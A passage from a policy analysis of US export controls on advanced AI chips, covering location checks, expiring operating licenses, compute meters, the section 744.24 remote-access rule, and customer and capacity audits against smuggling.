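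The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. This strongly supports using pings as the routine check, because the result did not depend on one set of assumptions. CSET still recommends inspections as a follow-up, for example to find out whether a chip in Johor that has stopped responding to pings is broken or gone.

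CSET would initially let companies use any method that meets its four criteria. These criteria are narrower than the Chip Security Act's list, which could allow inventories that CSET considers insecure. CSET also says mail-in inspections are not secure enough, but Avellar and Grunewald rate short-notice returns highly. The deadline may explain part of the disagreement, since Avellar and Grunewald's version gives the buyer only 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office.

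Feldgoise expects location checks to help enforcement by giving BIS leads and by forcing smugglers to spend money on getting around the checks. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The leads are easier to value, because BIS now has to choose which of many foreign data centers to visit with little idea of which chips are missing.

### GPS, network addresses and commercial products

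GPS can locate a phone to within a few meters, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of most data centers. An operator could run a cable from an antenna on the roof, but would then control the antenna and could feed the receiver a false signal. A GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust both the receiver and the signals that reached it, whereas in a delay check the landmark takes the measurement.

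Network addresses are even easier to disguise. Every machine on the internet communicates through an IP address, and commercial databases list roughly where each address is in use. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends traffic through a computer somewhere else, so a server in Shenzhen can appear under an address in Singapore. In *CPV*, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot developed a delay check for websites because users could evade older methods with false GPS coordinates and borrowed addresses. Its intended uses included online gambling and film licensing.

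Some companies sell geolocation products that combine several such signals and look for signs of tampering. GeoComply, one of these companies, wants regulators to use existing products like these for AI chips. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers count on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its real location. This describes the problem fairly, but GeoComply has an obvious interest in the solution. It is also used to weaker opponents, such as gamblers trying to bet from the wrong state with a phone and perhaps a VPN. A smuggler with $50 million of servers controls the building and its network and can hire engineers. CSET rejected GPS as insufficiently secure, along with methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

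An expert in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems regularly query one another to confirm that each is still present. The responses show that the machines are together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. This could complement a delay check, because using a landmark to locate a few chips in a cluster would provide some evidence of where the rest are.

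### What a delay check can miss

A delay check works only on a chip that has power and a network connection, so it cannot locate chips on a ship or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the Chip Security Act does not match the way companies build, deploy and move chips, and the objection is sound for chips in transit. US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method suits investigations of particular suspects better than routine monitoring. But a delay check can still reveal a diversion in transit afterward if the license sets a deadline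 for each chip's first check.

Some data centers are deliberately cut off from the internet, often because they handle government or military work, so an outside landmark cannot reach their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, presents on-site audits as the solution. A regulator should be wary of buyers who declare themselves offline only after delivery, since a landmark gets no response from either an offline data center or an empty one.

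The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone copied the key, another machine near the landmark could impersonate the chip and pass the timing check. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access, which a data center's owner has, may be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Until such a method works on large fleets, the key is the weakest point, although extracting keys from thousands of chips would take a smuggler far more effort than relabeling boxes.

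Finally, an operator can falsify the delays. Slowing the replies makes a chip look farther away, or leaves its location so uncertain that it could be almost anywhere. Mulligan notes that such a wide range is itself a warning sign. Making a chip look closer is more useful to a smuggler but harder. A connection faster than the verifier expected can fool an estimate based on ordinary internet speeds, but not one based on the speed of light. An adversary who took over a landmark could still falsify the measurement directly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry of where each chip should be and a dense network of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion.

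### What a license should require

A license should begin with a deadline for the first signed reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery, with extensions for construction delays. Without a deadline, a buyer could keep chips in boxes indefinitely, or claim to be doing so.

After that, daily checks at unpredictable times seem reasonable. Nvidia already runs its integrity checks daily, and answering a ping takes almost no computing. With monthly checks, stolen servers that left Malaysia the day after a successful reply could be running in Shenzhen for weeks before anyone noticed. A daily check might alert BIS while they were still at a port.

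A single standard of accuracy for the whole world would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. Licenses would work better if each one named the landmarks and the longest acceptable delay, since a landmark can measure delay directly. For chips in Kuala Lumpur, a limit of 13 milliseconds from a landmark in Singapore would be enough to exclude China. To also detect most moves to neighboring countries, BIS could set a limit of 2 milliseconds from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. Delay checks cannot prove that a chip is in a particular building, since CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. If a license restricts chips to one data center, as many would, the buyer also needs to keep an inventory that inspectors can check.

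Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers run the landmarks. Chipmakers know the hardware, but they lose a customer when a chip fails a check. It would be safer to divide the landmarks among several organizations, excluding the buyer and its affiliates. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a method for calculating locations from signed delay measurements that works even when a large fraction of the participants are dishonest, so BIS would not have to trust every landmark.

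BIS should also be able to see the raw results. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund explains that under the Chip Security Act, companies would keep the location data unless they had a problem to report. This would reassure foreign customers who don't want to send the US government live location data, but it would also leave the seller to decide whether to report its own customer. A license could let the company hold the data but require it to keep every signed reply, with its timing, for BIS to audit.

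Most missed replies will have innocent causes. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, and network failures would keep many more from replying for an hour or a day. When a single chip stops replying, the buyer should therefore have a few days to reconnect it or to report its serial number and where it went for repair. If a hundred chips stop replying at once, or chips reported as broken never reach a repair shop, BIS has grounds for an inspection.

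The license should treat a reply that is too slow the same as no reply. Both fail to show that the chip is where it should be, although they don't prove that it has moved. If one had milder consequences, a dishonest buyer would choose it.

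## Chips that need renewed authorization or report their use

A location check can reveal that a server has been moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, but it doesn't stop the server from running there just as well, perhaps for years. Some proposals would prevent that continued use. The simplest uses an operating license, a signed digital file that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. When the chip reaches that limit, it stops until its owner gets a new file from the seller or a government. The export license, which permits the sale itself, could require this feature.

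### An authorization that runs out

Two American research organizations proposed operating licenses for chips in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a security module that would block a chip whose firmware or operating license was out of date. RAND's report on hardware-enabled governance proposes slowing the chip instead. According to Ansari, the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its license expired. An H200 slowed that much would have an effective TPP of about 158, a thirtieth of the 4,800 threshold.

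Both schemes rely on expiry because a smuggler could easily block a stop signal by unplugging the network cable. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that chips in unknown places need a permission that lapses by itself, because nobody can reliably send them an "off" command.

An earlier design, which Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out in detail, might need only a firmware update. One license period has four steps:

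1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number, along with any other information the regulator wants, such as the chip's location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the license and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work.
3. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, permanently records the serial number so that nobody can use the file twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
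4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another valid license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

The regulator, presumably BIS under a US export license, decides whether to renew a chip's authorization. Petrie would not leave this decision to chipmakers, who have commercial reasons to avoid refusing a customer. Chipmakers could still distribute the approved files from their existing servers.

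A chip gets no new license file if the regulator refuses one or if the chip loses contact. A data center without internet access, which no delay check can reach, could email its chips' numbers from another computer. An owner with an unreliable connection could store several licenses in advance, but a buyer could also hoard licenses before diverting the chips. To prevent this, the regulator could issue a chip more licenses only after receiving a signed statement from the chip that it had used its earlier ones.

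An operating license does not show where a chip is. A smuggler could keep applying for licenses in the original buyer's name, and the license file would work equally well in Shenzhen. BIS would have to make renewal depend on a location check or an inspection. Suppose a buyer's chips must answer a landmark daily and renew their licenses every 30 days. If the servers leave Malaysia on day 10, the replies stop on day 11 and BIS refuses the next renewal. The chips can then run for at most about 20 more days, out of a working life of perhaps five years. With Petrie's firmware they might stop sooner, because switching off a server to move it wipes the remaining allowance, though not any unused licenses in storage.

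The 2025 hardware design also prevents hoarding of authorizations. Each authorization must respond to a new random number from the chip, and the allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each need their own authorization, and each controls some essential operation, such as routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks the 40,000 transistors allotted to each circuit look tight, because protecting against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage takes extra space.

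### A meter that reports or caps computing

Clock cycles show how long a chip has been running, but not how much arithmetic it has done. A meter could also track arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy use and traffic between chips. The H100 already has counters for most of these, and RAND suggested adapting them.

Under a monthly reporting condition, the chip would total its operations, sign the result and give it to the owner, who would forward it to BIS. BIS would compare the total with the use that the buyer had declared. A missing or implausible report would justify an inquiry, but the chip would keep working. A cap on operations, unlike a reporting condition, makes a stolen chip less valuable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which each chip gets a fixed budget of operations, and its user must request a new license once the budget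 is gone. The licensing authority could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited country.

The totals are hard to interpret. An H200 working at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 30 days, so 10,000 of them perform about 10<sup>25</sup>. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. But the meters would show the same total if the 10,000 chips had spent the month on small jobs for unrelated customers. Heavy traffic between chips would suggest one large job, but that job could be either training a model or running a very large one.

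Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest basis for a meter and the weakest against a dishonest owner. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. They would suit a cloud company that already cooperates with BIS better than an unknown reseller. Petrie suggests comparing several meters on the same chip and canceling the chip's remaining allowance if they disagree, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

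### A processor that checks the rules first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would apply rules to the computations a chip runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. The report is the first of three that ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned.

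One proposal would require regular firmware updates, such as every three months, and that interval could serve as the license period. At the start of the period, the owner installs signed rules, such as a limit on the size of any training run. Each chip's guarantee processor attaches a record to every intermediate result showing how much computing went into it. The records pass from chip to chip with the results, so the processors can add up the computing behind one model even if 10,000 chips contributed. The processors block any step that would take a run past its limit. At the end of the period, the owner can prove to BIS that every run stayed within the limit without revealing the exact totals or the model.

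The owner, one government or a group of governments could hold the power to approve the next update. For an export condition, the approvers would have to include BIS or someone BIS trusts. Without an update, the chip would either stop working or fall back on baseline rules, which might permit small clusters and certain preapproved models. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

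The same processor could enforce a location condition without waiting for an official to act, by restricting the chip whenever the chip failed to confirm that it was near a trusted landmark. But the processor cannot check the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

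### When an exporting state could require them

Development times vary greatly, and the estimates assume that chipmakers take part.

| Feature | Estimated development time | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating license in firmware | About a year (Petrie) | Near-term if built on existing commercial security features |
| Operating license in hardware | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) | Needs research and development |
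| Tamper-resistant meter | 18 months to 4 years | Needs research and development |
| Guarantee processor built into the chip | 1 to 4 years (Petrie and Aarne) | Needs research and development |

Ansari uses "needs research and development" for features that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The last estimate comes from the second flexHEG report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which adds 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. That total matters most for a treaty meant to cover all frontier AI. An export condition could apply to new shipments as soon as suitable chips were on sale, although buyers might prefer older chips without the feature.

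Petrie and Aarne also consider replacing the network card in existing servers with one that acts as the guarantee processor. This would be quicker, but an owner could more easily separate the card from the chip. Their rough guess is that AI developers could bear an extra cost of about 5% if regulations required the feature.

The firmware license is the only one of these features that BIS could plausibly demand within about a year. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary protections, but they do not specify how much secure memory is free to record used licenses. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are free, and each license would use at least one. With 60 free bits, a chip could have monthly licenses for five years, but weekly ones for little more than a year. An attacker could also get a chip to accept altered firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the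 firmware's signature, though doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult.

Rebuilding.tech has drafted a rule that would limit companies in certain higher-risk countries to 200 H100-equivalent chips a year under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, or allow the full 1,700 if the chips earned a security certificate. To earn it, a chip model would need location checks, a way to cut its performance sharply (such as a revocable operating license), or both. The location option would be available from 60 days after publication and the performance option from 10 months. Ten months might be enough for firmware but not for new hardware. Since location checks alone would qualify, many exporters would probably add only those. Because the Diffusion Rule is gone, the scheme would need a new legal basis.

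The Chip Security Act is unlikely to require these features, given its clause on kill switches, so a requirement is more likely to come through individual export licenses. CNAS suggested starting with such licenses, which would require firmware on chips already due to go to places with a high risk of diversion. The next stage would be hardware that makes tampering evident, backed by occasional inspections. The last would be hardware that resists tampering and so needs fewer inspections.

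### Whether an off-switch makes larger sales safe

One argument for selling more of these chips is that they would be less profitable to smuggle. People pay a premium for a smuggled chip because they expect to use it for years, and few would pay much for one that might stop working within a month. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this argument about chips that need a remotely controlled permission to run, which the authorities would withdraw if the chips were diverted. CNAS (2024) gives the example of the security module in iPhones, which helps deter theft by running only legitimate software.

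If diverting chips becomes less profitable, a government can allow sales to buyers it trusts less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that if Washington could find and deactivate diverted chips, it would have less reason to restrict sales to entire countries through which smugglers might send chips to China. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly expect that effective checks on how buyers use chips could bring American companies more revenue than sweeping country bans do. In 2024, CNAS wanted Commerce to promise chipmakers access to export markets in return for specified security features. Sales that would otherwise be lost would then fund the research without public money.

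All of this depends on the lock still working after delivery. If someone finds a firmware flaw that defeats the lock on every chip of a model, the government cannot take back the chips it approved on the strength of that lock. CNAS and Rebuilding.tech disagree about how much of that risk to accept. CNAS suggested easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China as one possible reward, whereas Rebuilding.tech rules out using these features to justify sales to China or Russia because a determined state might defeat them.

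Rebuilding.tech's position is more convincing for the chips available now. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one, but a state that found a firmware flaw would not need to. Rebuilding.tech's draft would also give certified chips only the quota that all chips had under the Diffusion Rule, so the United States would be no worse off than under that rule if the locks were broken. Until outside experts have tried hard to break them, firmware locks are a good extra precaution on sales that BIS would approve anyway.

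### What the buyer risks

A fault in the renewal system could leave an honest buyer unable to use its chips. If each chip in a 20,000-chip data center rents for $2.50 an hour, a one-day stoppage costs $1.2 million in revenue. Petrie recommends licenses that last long enough to restore contact, perhaps several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. Longer licenses reduce the risk of an outage but also let smuggled chips run longer without renewal.

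The renewal system would also be an attractive target. A thief who copied the government's signing key could authorize any number of diverted chips. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips that depended on it would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the key in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign. In this hardware design, the public key used to check signatures is part of the chip's wiring, so if the signing key were stolen, BIS could not switch already exported chips to a new one.

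Political pressure is harder to prevent through engineering. The US government can already delay a country's next shipment during a dispute, but operating licenses would also let it disable chips that a buyer has already paid for and installed, even if the buyer has broken no rule. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically "speculative" for this reason, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a country's reactors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways.

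Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For chips exported to Malaysia, the effect would depend heavily on who must approve a license renewal. If either the American or the Malaysian government could renew a license alone, Malaysia could protect its companies from American pressure, but it could also keep a diverted chip running. If both had to sign, either could shut down the data center by refusing to sign.

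A baseline set of rules would also limit the harm by letting some uses continue after a license lapsed, such as a hospital running an approved model. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. But the rules would leave a smuggled chip with some value, and any loophole in them would be hard to close because the owner could decline an update that fixed it. An export license could also list the only grounds for refusing renewal, such as missed location checks or a failed inspection, and require advance notice. If the US government refused for some other reason, the buyer could bring a legal complaint, but its chips would be idle while the complaint was heard.

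## Restricting who uses the chips and what they train

A server can pass every location check and renew its operating license on time while its owner rents it to a company that would not have been allowed to buy it. The customer logs in over the internet, uploads its code and data, runs the job and downloads the result. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could carry to Shanghai in a little over two hours.

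BIS had long held that selling remote access to computing power was not an export, and by 2026 this gap had become a political problem. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November 2026 rule closes part of the gap by regulating the chips rather than declaring rentals to be exports. Anyone who sends chips to a data center, or changes what the chips do there, may need a license because of the customers the data center serves.

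### Section 744.24

Under the new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, a party needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply a large amount of computing to a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes how BIS increasingly relies on this part of the definition. A distributor that sold 1,000 H100s to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur would have trouble denying knowledge if the company advertised mainly to developers in Shenzhen.

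The license requirement applies to a customer if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is in Macau or a D:5 country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the 22 countries in D:5 when BIS published the Diffusion Rule, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The rule also directs exporters and data centers to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control from these places. That inquiry is broader than the license requirement. It should reveal a Beijing fund's 30% stake in a Singapore startup, for example, but the stake alone would not obviously place the startup's headquarters in China.

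The amount of computing has to exceed 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs arithmetic at the same speed as the H200, so its TPP is also 15,832 in the version for large servers. The Diffusion Rule's figures agree closely: Perkins Coie equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. The calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. They require 95 eight-chip servers, which need about one megawatt of power. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would be enough.

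TPP measures speed, not total work, so a customer can rent 757 H100s for a day or for three years without exceeding the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 757 chips would need about five months. The threshold therefore makes it hard to train a model near today's frontier in one place, but a customer could still train one that would have been impressive two years ago, or run a newer one for paying users.

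Computing at several sites counts together if the data centers are linked, which according to Morrison Foerster means they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. The rule's preamble refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms rent 100 H100s each, the total passes the threshold although no single firm comes close. A cautious operator would add them up until BIS gives an answer. BIS may have to consult the Treasury Department and the National Security Council first, since its press release, BIS (2026), credits them with writing the rule.

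The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Thai data center bought its chips for local universities and later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Shenzhen, it needs a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips secondhand. The control also covers American chips built into foreign servers. US rules often exempt foreign products with a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption is not available here.

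Commercial recommender systems are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption is the only part of the license requirement that depends on what the customer computes. The requirement is otherwise the same for training a language model, running one or simulating a car crash.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, not just apply for one. The stated penalty for continuing to serve them without a license is that the operator will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would block new chip exports to the operator rather than prosecute it over the chips it already has. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, which may explain the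 choice of penalty. Losing access to new chips would matter a great deal to a growing cloud company but very little to one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals to Chinese companies. For example, a license could let a data center rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese carmaker for crash simulations, limit access to named subsidiaries, and forbid training language models.

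### Earlier limits on training

BIS tried to restrict what foreign data centers trained before it restricted how much they could rent out. Under the validated end user program for data centers, which opened in 2024, officials could reject a cloud company whose clients worried them, or restrict its services.

The Diffusion Rule divided these approved operators into two kinds. JD Supra's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands* describes "universal" status for companies from a list of favored countries and national status for others. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The two thresholds are far apart, since 758 H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take more than ten years to perform that many operations. The November 2026 rule removes the control on weights and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The 2024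 program is older than the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal should not by itself end the program.

When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned in a policy statement that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction programs in D:5 countries and Macau (BIS 2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the activities that may need a license if a party knows that the model will serve one of these purposes. They include selling chips to a foreign cloud provider that will train the model, using chips the provider already owns to train it, and, for Americans, helping with the training.

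This statement still matters because it sets no minimum size. A data center that knowingly trains a model for Chinese military intelligence on 100 H100s is far below the threshold in section 744.24, but the older restriction applies to it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the 2025 guidance is not itself a regulation, though it raises the diligence that BIS expects. Its legal force comes from catch-all controls on dangerous end uses, which survive the repeal of the Diffusion Rule.

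The 2025 approach is weak because it depends on someone knowing what a model is for. A model that summarizes Indonesian newspapers may serve a hotel chain or an intelligence agency, and the cloud provider sees the same job either way. Section 744.24 avoids this problem by covering customers based only on where they come from and how much computing they rent. As a result, it also covers many harmless jobs, which BIS then has to sort out through licensing.

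The January 2026 terms for H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) also remain in place. Their screening condition relies on a buyer in China to turn away other companies in China, which is a lot to expect when BIS cannot easily inspect the buyer.

### Checking the customer

A cloud provider can start with the checks a bank makes when it opens a business account. It obtains the customer's registration papers, traces its owners up to the ultimate parent, confirms who pays the bills, and repeats these checks when the ownership changes. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to run customer identification programs. The proposal concerned data centers in the United States, which section 744.24 appears not to cover because installing chips there is not an export.

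i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response from the industry, notes that most of the group's members are small or medium-sized businesses. Checking every foreign account could be a real burden for them. A high threshold makes the task much lighter. At $2.50 an hour, a customer with 758 H100s pays about $1.4 million a month, and even a large provider has few customers of that size. It can afford to have someone look at each of them properly.

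A customer's documents can be valid and still mislead, so the provider should also compare the declared use with the customer's business. A furniture exporter with 12 employees and $3 million in annual revenue has no evident need for 1,000 H100s and no evident way to pay the $22 million a year they cost. Either someone else is paying or the company is reselling the computing. Resale deserves particular attention because section 744.24 also covers indirect access. A provider could require resellers to name their large customers and check a sample of those customers.

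A patient buyer can still get past both checks by setting up a plausible company with an office, a website and a few real clients. Identity checks work best against firms that want to protect their reputations, including most of the big Chinese technology companies, which do business worldwide.

### Auditing the capacity sold

An identity check covers only the customers that a provider discloses. In a capacity audit, an auditor looks for computing that the provider has not accounted for. The auditor multiplies the number of installed chips by the hours in the month and subtracts the chip-hours the provider can explain.

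Take a provider with 5,000 H100s. In a month of 730 hours they offer 3.65 million chip-hours.

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 3,650,000 |
| Billed to named customers | 2,200,000 |
| The provider's own work | 300,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 350,000 |
| Unexplained | 800,000 |

The unexplained part equals nearly 1,100 chips running all month, well above the threshold. It might come from a bookkeeping error or from a Chinese customer who pays through another company. The auditor can then ask for the electricity records, because a provider that claims its chips were idle should have a smaller power bill.

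BIS has used power as a guide before. Under its May 2025 due diligence guidance, data centers above 10 megawatts warranted extra review, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. That is about ten times the power that 758 H100s need, so an exporter that still screens by the 2025 figure would miss many data centers that could cross the new threshold.

Comparing totals would not catch a provider that bills 800,000 chip-hours to a shell company in Jakarta, because the totals would still balance. The auditor also has to check who is behind each account, starting with the largest.

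### What attestation adds

Chip attestation strengthens the audit more than it strengthens the identity check. If every chip signs a statement of its identity, the provider cannot easily leave 1,000 chips off the inventory and rent them out secretly. If chips could also sign a reliable count of their working hours, the auditor would not have to trust the provider's logs. Such a count would require the tamper-resistant meters that are still years away.

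A signature from the chip does not identify the remote user. The chip holds no data on who owns the account, and the people using an account registered in Jakarta can be in Hangzhou.

Today's attestation also does not show what the chip is computing, because it covers only firmware and settings. A provider could have its servers sign a fingerprint of the program a customer loads, which an auditor would compare with an approved version. This might work for a fixed program that only serves finished recommendations. It works badly for training, because the same general program can train very different models depending on the data and settings. Customers would also resist handing their code to an auditor. Many already pay for confidential computing, a feature of the H100 and later chips that encrypts a job so that even the cloud provider cannot read it.

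### A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary

The rules work best when a subsidiary is open about having a parent in China. Such a subsidiary needs a license to buy any number of H100s. Some exporters were unsure of this after the Diffusion Rule ended, until BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) settled the matter. If the subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in someone else's data center, section 744.24 applies because its parent is in China. A holding company in the Cayman Islands makes no difference if the group's real headquarters are in Shenzhen.

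The rules are stricter on sales than on rentals, though. An application to sell the subsidiary ten chips faces a presumption of denial, while an application to rent it 1,000 gets case-by-case review, and renting it 700 usually needs no license. This has some logic, since a data center can cut off a tenant but a sold chip is hard to recover. Still, a Chinese company that wants computing power has a strong incentive to rent it in modest amounts.

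A subsidiary may also have bought chips during the period of confusion. The May 2026 guidance let bona fide data center operators keep using their existing chips until further notice. If such a subsidiary supplies its parent with more than 12,000,000 TPP, it now seems to need a license by February 17, like any other provider.

A company is harder to classify if it has no corporate parent and its founders move its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. BIS would have to decide where the company is really run from, and a registry extract would not be enough to establish that.

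### One customer across several clouds

Suppose a Shanghai company rents 600 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, in Singapore, Japan and Brazil. Each provider supplies about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the threshold. Together they supply 28.5 million, more than twice the threshold, but nobody needs a license under section 744.24 unless the data centers count as linked.

Splitting its order makes it harder for the company to train one model on all the chips, because chips training a model together exchange data constantly and connections across an ocean are much slower than those inside a building. But the company could train one model in Japan, run another in Singapore and use the Brazilian chips for experiments, without connecting them. If it used its own software to join the three sites into one system, they might become legally linked, but the providers would probably have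 no way of knowing.

A Chinese customer that splits its rentals among providers can stay below the limit at each one, so better checks by individual providers would not catch it. BIS could require providers to report every customer with a D:5 or Macau parent that rents more than, say, 1,000,000 TPP, or about 63 H100s, and could then total the rentals by ultimate parent. It could write the reporting duty into the licenses that the new rule requires for Singapore, Brazil and three other countries. Japan is not on that list, so BIS would need a different legal basis there. Lowering the limit instead would be simpler, but it would cover many small customers, and larger ones could still split their rentals.

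### A recommender cluster that later trains a language model

A Chinese shopping company rents 3,000 H100s in Malaysia to choose which products to show its users. The rental is exempt. Eight months later, its engineers use 2,000 of the chips to train a language model, which they can do without telling the data center or physically accessing the machines.

This change needs a license under the rule, because the chips have gone from an exempt use to a controlled one and 2,000 H100s are far above the threshold. But nearly all the checks would miss it, because the customer, its ownership and the number of chips it pays for haven't changed, and the chips are all where they should be.

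The remaining evidence is how the chips are used. The load on a system that serves shoppers falls at night, while training a large language model tends to keep thousands of chips near full load for weeks, with heavy traffic among them. A sudden change from one pattern to the other would justify an inquiry, but it would not prove much, because recommender systems also need training and the large ones increasingly use transformers, the same kind of network as language models. A customer who expected to be watched could also train more slowly, on fewer chips at a time.

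BIS could improve the odds by using the license that the chips need to enter Malaysia to require the data center to keep load and traffic records for exempt customers, make those customers agree to give notice before any change of use, and let an auditor examine the actual job when the load or traffic pattern changes. BIS should also say whether chips doing exempt work count toward the 12,000,000. If they don't, the shopping company could move 700 of its 3,000 chips to language models and still comply with the rule.

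## Inspections, audits and penalties after shipment

When a chip stops responding or a data center's load suddenly changes, BIS has little more than a reason to investigate. Someone then has to compare the records with the machines. If machines are missing, BIS also needs a penalty severe enough to matter to the buyer.

### Export records

Before the chips leave, the American exporter or its freight forwarder files the details of each shipment in the government's Automated Export System and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS can see these filings. Avellar and Grunewald propose taking a random sample of chips and tracing each one through its license, invoice, carrier's documents and the receiving warehouse's log. The exporter's staff, an outside auditor or BIS could do this. The audit would cost little because language models can do much of the reading.

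A smuggler can forge a full set of documents, so consistent paperwork doesn't prove that the chips are where they should be. The records also tend to stop at the first foreign reseller. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

Some chips go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, so there is no American export filing for them. A proposal from CNAS (2025) would help by having BIS require a notice whenever someone exports, reexports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip.

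The filings also add up everything a company has ever received, rather than what it has now. BIS's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, but data centers with validated end-user status must keep them and report twice a year. A license could impose the same duty on anyone else. Without it, an inspector may have no reliable list to check.

### BIS's own checks

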